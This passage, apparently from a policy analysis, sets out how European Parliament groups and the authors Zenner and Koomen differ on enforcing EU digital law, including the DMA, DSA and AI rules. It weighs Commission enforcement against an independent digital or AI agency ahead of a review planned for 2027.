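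Parliament is divided between pushing the Commission harder and replacing it as enforcer. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls the Commission's political support essential to enforcement, which assumes that the Commission will remain in charge. According to CERRE, the Greens want a digital enforcement agency, and Zenner and Koomen list the liberal group Renew Europe as a supporter of an independent agency for the DSA. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian Socialist, called in the spring for a European agency for AI alone.

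The European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, has not taken up the idea, although Zenner works for one of its members, Axel Voss. In 2020 Voss proposed an amendment to delete Parliament's call for a European AI agency. Zenner states that the views in the paper are his own, so the paper is not evidence that Voss has changed his mind.

Zenner's proposal has become more cautious. CERRE notes that in May 2025 he and several co-authors called for an agency that could permanently ban companies that systematically broke EU law or acted for a foreign adversary. The 2026 plan drops the permanent bans and gives the agency a more limited role against foreign interference, which it could take on only after lawmakers create a legal basis. These changes should make the agency easier to defend in court and less alarming to governments.

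The Commission's review of EU digital law, planned for early 2027, will be the first real test of support for the proposals. Zenner and Koomen want the Commission to propose the forum alongside the review. The Commission could accept the forum without losing any powers, then argue that better coordination has made an agency unnecessary.
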